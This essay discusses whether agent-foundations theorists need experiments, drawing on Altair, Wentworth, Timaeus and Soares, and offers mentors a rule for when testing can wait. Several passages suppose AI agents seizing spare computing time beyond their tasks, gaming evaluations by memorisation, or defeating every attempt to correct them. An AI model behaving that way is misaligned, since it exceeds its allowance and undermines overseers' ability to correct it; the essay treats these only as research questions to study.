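Powerful agents don't exist yet, and Altair expects them to be deadly by default, so the danger of building one to see what happens would far outweigh the value of the information. Researchers can experiment on existing AI models, but Altair thinks these don't display the phenomenon they want to study, so the experiments would measure something else.

Altair also thinks that theorists of agency don't need more data. Early chemists did, because many different laws would have fitted what they saw, and thinking harder couldn't have told them which were right. AI researchers already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. They want to know what those laws will lead to, such as how many AI systems will seek power as a means to some other goal. Altair believes the answer already follows from what we know, as the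 truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms, and that researchers only lack the understanding to work it out. Altair therefore compares running an experiment to "checking a box" on a bureaucratic form.

Altair's model for this is the theory of computation. A sum is the same whether transistors, brass gears or a clerk with a pencil carry it out, so once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could prove a great deal without building anything. People invented general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have developed the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine, but thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have if they had believed the world depended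 on it.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that someone who knows the laws can derive what follows from them. People who trained neural networks knew the exact rule for gradient descent, but they discovered the plateau in sharpness only through experiments. One reader of Altair's post made the general point that agents may resemble other complex systems, where some behaviour can't be predicted without simulating it.

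The founders of computability theory also had a way to check their definitions. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed very different-looking definitions of computation, and mathematicians proved that they all covered the same functions. Agent foundations has several definitions of an agent but no comparable proof that they agree. Such a proof would be a much better reason to do without experiments than the analogy with computability theory.

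### What readers answered

A critic from outside the field replied that theorists do have agents to study, both humans and the AI models that anyone can query cheaply. If a theory of agency implies nothing about either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems, which may be just as messy. The critic also denied that theorists already have the data they need. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and a useful theory would show which aspects of thinking are agent-like and which are not.

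A theorist can answer this, but only by stating the conditions under which the theory applies. The theory of superconductors implies that lead loses all electrical resistance below about −266 °C, so lead's ordinary behavior at room temperature doesn't count against it. A theory of agency might likewise apply only to sufficiently capable systems. Its author would then have to say how capable a system must be, and how to tell whether it is that capable.

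The critic also objected to relying on famous examples, because mathematicians have invented far more elegant structures than anyone has found a use for, and people remember the useful ones. The neat definition of computation may be an exception, since many other intuitive ideas have never had one. Another reader defended pure thought by citing, among other examples, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Leo Szilard's work on Maxwell's demon and Turing's machines. This reader added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a success rate doesn't measure how much the successes were worth. The critic replied that those ideas lasted because experimenters later tested them.

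The examples are more mixed than either side suggests. Theorists can correct one another without an experiment, as they did over Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules with a tiny trapdoor and so appears to break the second law of thermodynamics. Szilard argued in 1929 that the demon's measurements must increase entropy. Later physicists concluded on paper that the unavoidable increase comes from erasing the demon's memory, long before anyone could measure so small an effect.

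Einstein's case is harder for both sides to use. In 1911, with his theory of gravity still unfinished, he predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the figure he reached in 1915. A mentor who insisted on a prediction in 1911 would have got a wrong one, but it was precise enough that a good measurement would have shown the theory was incomplete.

Turing may not belong on the list. Altair described Turing's 1936 paper as an attempt to understand computation in order to build better computers, but readers objected that Turing was solving a problem in pure logic, and Altair admitted not being very confident. If the readers are right, Turing's machines are mathematics that happened to become useful, whereas Altair is trying to produce mathematics for a particular purpose.

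One reader thought string theory was a closer comparison. String theorists study energies that no experiment can reach and use the known particles mainly as facts for the theory to fit. In the reader's view, agent foundations does the same with idealised superintelligence, and unlike the early computer scientists, its researchers can't expect to run experiments later. Altair called this a misconception and said the goal was a theory of agency in general, with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The reader asked for examples of those predictions.

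Another researcher had predicted that language models would approximate Solomonoff induction reasonably well from examples in their prompt, with no extra training. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to patterns that short computer programs can produce. The researcher reported that the models apparently do approximate it, but admitted that the evidence was very loose. "Reasonably well" sets no threshold, and any system trained to predict varied text would probably learn to favour simple patterns. Still, the example shows that a theorist of ideal reasoning can find something to predict about an existing model.

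Altair later explained that "experiments" had not meant all contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions match the world, and intends to look for concrete applications once there is a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years there was still no such theory, and Altair would not be surprised if it took a few more. So Altair and the critics disagree more about when a theory should be tested against evidence than about whether it should be. Waiting is reasonable for an independent researcher, but it creates a practical problem for a mentor, because a mentee can keep postponing the test for years.

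### What the agents of late 2026 change

Altair's first premise has weakened since then. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time at some checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A system can hardly do that without pursuing a goal through many steps and trying another approach when one fails. Anyone who says that existing models don't display agency has to explain what these models are missing.

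Some of Altair's own questions have therefore become measurable. For example, a theorist who expects agents with almost any goal to gather resources could predict how many agents will take spare computing time that their tasks don't need. To test the prediction, the theorist could give agents long tasks with unrelated goals in a sealed environment where spare computing time is available. The agents might take it only because they are copying people, who also hoard, so the theorist would need a version of the task in which a person would have no reason to take more.

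But an agent that can finish a day's programming is still far from the fatally powerful agents that concern Altair. Nobody can yet observe a system that can defeat every attempt to correct it. Finishing a task also doesn't prove that a system is an agent in the theorist's sense, since a program that keeps retrying until the tests pass might finish it too. A theorist who makes that objection should be able to name a measurement on which such an agent and such a program would differ, and would then have a prediction. The rest of Altair's argument, that researchers lack understanding rather than data, doesn't depend on how capable the agents are.

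Programming agents have also made tests quicker to carry out. In March 2026 a contributor to *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* reported that one of them, Claude Code, handled simple empirical tests well. A weakly relevant test is easier to justify when it takes an afternoon, but it is also more tempting, because a month spent thinking about a definition seems long by comparison.

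### Easier questions

Wentworth wants theorists to get information from the world, but he also wrote a harsh account of how researchers drift toward easy problems. *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he published in December 2024, compares the field to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, neither of whom does anything foolish. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even if its overseers' sensors are giving false readings. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on AI safety via debate. He produces some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress, keeps his funding and stays in the field.

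A strict deadline for predictions would speed up the shift toward what can be tested now. Suppose 100 mentees start, half on hard questions and half on easy ones, and a programme keeps only those who test a prediction by the end of the summer. If 60 per cent of the easy projects and 10 per cent of the hard ones meet the deadline, 30 mentees remain on easy questions and five on hard ones. Mentees on easy questions then outnumber those on hard ones six to one, even though nobody has changed topic.

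People also change topic. Wentworth's third newcomer, Carol, briefly wonders whether Alice's problem has a solution that doesn't rely on the sensors. She can't see where to begin, so she turns back to something easier and justifies it afterwards. She may add an assumption and declare the problem impossible without it, or say that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part.

Wentworth concedes that the easy problems may be the right ones, but he assumes that most of the field has chosen badly. One reader thought the opposite, that the field's worst mistake was starting experiments so late. Early theorists sometimes assumed unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an agent's decisions and the world, and neither assumption fits a neural network. Wentworth mostly blames recruitment, because he thinks people need roughly the technical level of a physics postdoc to make progress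 on the hard problems. If he is right, a mentor would gain little by dropping the requirement, since most newcomers would avoid the hard problems anyway.

Among the three research lines, Timaeus is the clearest candidate for this pull. In its review of 2024, Timaeus said it would focus particularly in 2025 on techniques that could make current and near-future frontier models safer. It planned to use SLT to check whether a model had passed an evaluation by memorising answers, and to study how far a thief could compress a model's weights to make them easier to smuggle out. Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete improvements within 6 to 12 months. It expected work on real systems to validate its techniques, inform its approach to later systems and build the credibility it would need to influence their development.

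Timaeus explained this by saying that it had first needed to verify the basic science and make its methods work on large models, and could now put them to use. People usually want a successful theory to lead to such uses. Someone who distrusts the requirement could instead see a theory group choosing questions because they are easy to test, though Timaeus also planned more abstract work that year, including exact results for a version of Turing machines to which calculus applies.

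Its leaders' next project supports the innocent reading. In June 2026 they helped to found Resolution, which aims to find, before anyone trains a superintelligence, principled reasons to expect that it will be safe. Part of the plan is to prove that certain training methods would eventually lead to safe behaviour, under assumptions that real networks may not strictly meet. Years of measuring networks evidently didn't prevent these researchers from returning to a harder question. Resolution still takes the danger seriously. It stayed independent partly because researchers inside AI companies find it hard to resist urgent work on present systems, and it says this is a concern within its own organisation too.

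Funding no longer goes only to work on present models. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling it the funder's biggest grant for technical AI safety. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a contribution of about £5.6 million to a fund for alignment research that covers computational complexity and game theory, which OpenAI made because it thinks current methods may not scale as expected. But when Resolution explained why good theorists would want to join, it mentioned that Timaeus had connected pure theory to applications at the billion-parameter scale. Mentees will notice that theorists may still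 need experiments on networks to earn a reputation.

### Substitutes and missing claims

A mentee can also keep the original question but change what its words mean. Robert Adragna, a fellow in Altair's programme over the winter of 2025–26, set out to ask whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is evidence for natural abstractions at all, and whether anyone could build a data set that represents the world without bias. These are good questions to settle before measuring anything. Suppose two image networks get a high similarity score because both learned to spot a photo agency's watermark on its pictures of horses. A mentee who has started to use "natural abstraction" to mean "high similarity score" will count this as a success, although the watermark is not a feature of horses.

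Research on SLT nearly ran into this problem. Timaeus lists the claim that networks learn in stages among the predictions it has verified. Its researchers used points on the curve of the local learning coefficient to mark where stages begin and end. If "stage" had meant only the stretch between two such points, almost any uneven curve would have confirmed the prediction. The researchers avoided this by separately looking for changes in what the model had learned.

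It is harder to tell whether researchers have dropped untestable claims, because they rarely report which claims they have dropped. Little in the three research lines suggests that they have. Wentworth's latest plan is mostly about questions that no small network could settle, such as why the same kinds of diagram work for electronic circuits and for so many other systems. Murfet gave up the claim that SLT explains why neural networks in particular generalise, but because of an argument, not because the claim was hard to test. The work on single attention heads is a less clear case, because its successful predictions didn't depend on Watanabe's theorem. A group could publish many successful tests like these while its central theorem remained untested.

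Theorists who never run experiments have their own bias, toward whatever they can prove. A reader of Wentworth's plan made this criticism of SLT, because its standard form leaves out the small local steps by which real networks learn. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, the number of steps needed to learn it grows roughly like *e* to the power 1,000*c*, where *c* depends on the algorithm. If the network can learn it in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the exponent is only 50*c*. With *c* at 0.1, the first case takes about 10⁴³ steps and the second about 150. The reader had not worked this argument out properly, but it shows how the easier mathematics could leave out something that largely determines what a network can learn. A mentor who waives the requirement may therefore only replace a bias toward what can be tested with a bias toward what can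 be proved.

### Checks that need no network

John Wentworth's alternative is to test the mathematics on ordinary physical systems, and his plan at the end of 2025 uses a gas in a box as its main example. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. If each collision multiplies it by ten, an observer who starts with an error of one part in 10²⁰ knows nothing useful about an air molecule's motion after 20 collisions, which take about three billionths of a second. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help to predict the gas, for a superintelligence as much as for a person.

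The gas is a poor test of the theory, however, because physicists already knew the answer and the theory began from cases like it. A mentee would learn more by choosing a system that played no part in building the theory and writing down which summaries should matter before opening a textbook. The theory can also fail on such systems. When Wentworth asked why simple diagrams describe so many systems, a reader suggested that people only draw diagrams where they work. For example, methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, and no diagram that a person could follow explains the difference.

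Another of Wentworth's readers recommended more patience and quoted Francis Bacon, who wanted scientists to climb gradually through principles of middling generality rather than leap from a few particulars to the most general axioms. The reader thought natural latents lumped together importantly different things, such as one particular tree and the general concept of a tree, which linguists distinguish in introductory courses. Einstein's leaps show that Bacon's rule has exceptions, and a mentee could go on cataloguing examples forever. But a mentee could take 30 everyday words in a week, including awkward ones such as "debt" and "Tuesday", and work out whether each counts as natural under the theory. If the theory leaves half of them undecided, its definition isn't ready to be applied to a neural network.

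A third check is to have someone else restate the theory. Nate Soares, who shared Wentworth's hopes for natural abstractions, questioned him for much of a 36-hour journey and published a review in 2023. Wentworth had claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market will sometimes refuse a certain gain. Soares restated this as an example with two people and two offers. Alice refuses the first offer because she would lose $1 while Bob gained $3. Bob refuses the second because he would lose $1 while Alice gained $3. Accepting both would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares pointed out that two sensible people would take both offers and settle up between themselves, or agree in advance to do so. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, but only after Soares had failed several times to make the point in abstract terms.

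Soares also tried to construct a small example of one of the theorems about information that survives at a distance. He found that finite cases didn't approach the infinite result. Since there are only finitely many windows, the theorem implied nothing about a concept like "window".

Doing this took a skilled and stubborn reader, and such readers are scarce. Restating a theory also can't reveal facts that nobody has thought of, such as the handful of odd digits that dominated Wentworth's classifier. Soares still found two serious problems this way, without training a model.

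### When a mentor can wait

No mentor seems to have published a rule for delaying or waiving the requirement. The rule below is an inference from these arguments and the three research lines, not an established practice.

A mentee should test a claim on trained networks now if the claim covers them, or if the mentee cites them in its support. Someone who treats matching neurons in two networks as evidence for a theory has to accept a failure to match as evidence against it. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore can't wait, because it is about many kinds of learning system and its defenders point to existing ones. Altair's work can wait, since there is no theory yet from which to derive anything. In each case the mentee owes something:

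| The claim | What the mentee owes now |
|---|---|
| Covers present networks, or relies on them as evidence | A prediction about a trained network |
| Applies only to more capable systems | The capability that would make it apply, a way to recognise it, and a prediction about a toy model or physical system |
| Is a theorem about ideal agents | The proof, and a list of the assumptions that present systems violate |
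| Is still only a definition | A worked example with numbers, an awkward case that somebody else chose, and a colleague's restatement |

Claims about more capable systems need the most care, because theorists can keep changing how capable a system must be for their theory to apply. A mentee might write that a theory applies to agents that can pursue a goal for a month without help. If evaluators later report such an agent, the mentee has to make a prediction about it or explain in writing why that threshold was wrong.

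To notice when a project is shifting toward what can be tested now, the mentor can ask in the first week for a dated list of everything the framework is supposed to imply. It is a bad sign if claims later disappear from the list with no argument or result against them. It is also a bad sign if the mentee starts using the names of a measurement and a concept interchangeably, and can't describe a case where the measurement would be high and the concept absent. The mentor should also be suspicious if the mentee introduces an assumption while insisting that the problem is impossible without it, or changes the question just after learning what the available code can measure.

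Mentees often have good reasons to change their question. The mentor can ask what result on the new question would change the mentee's mind about the old one. If the mentee can't think of one, the new project may still be worth doing, but the mentee shouldn't present it as a test of the original theory.
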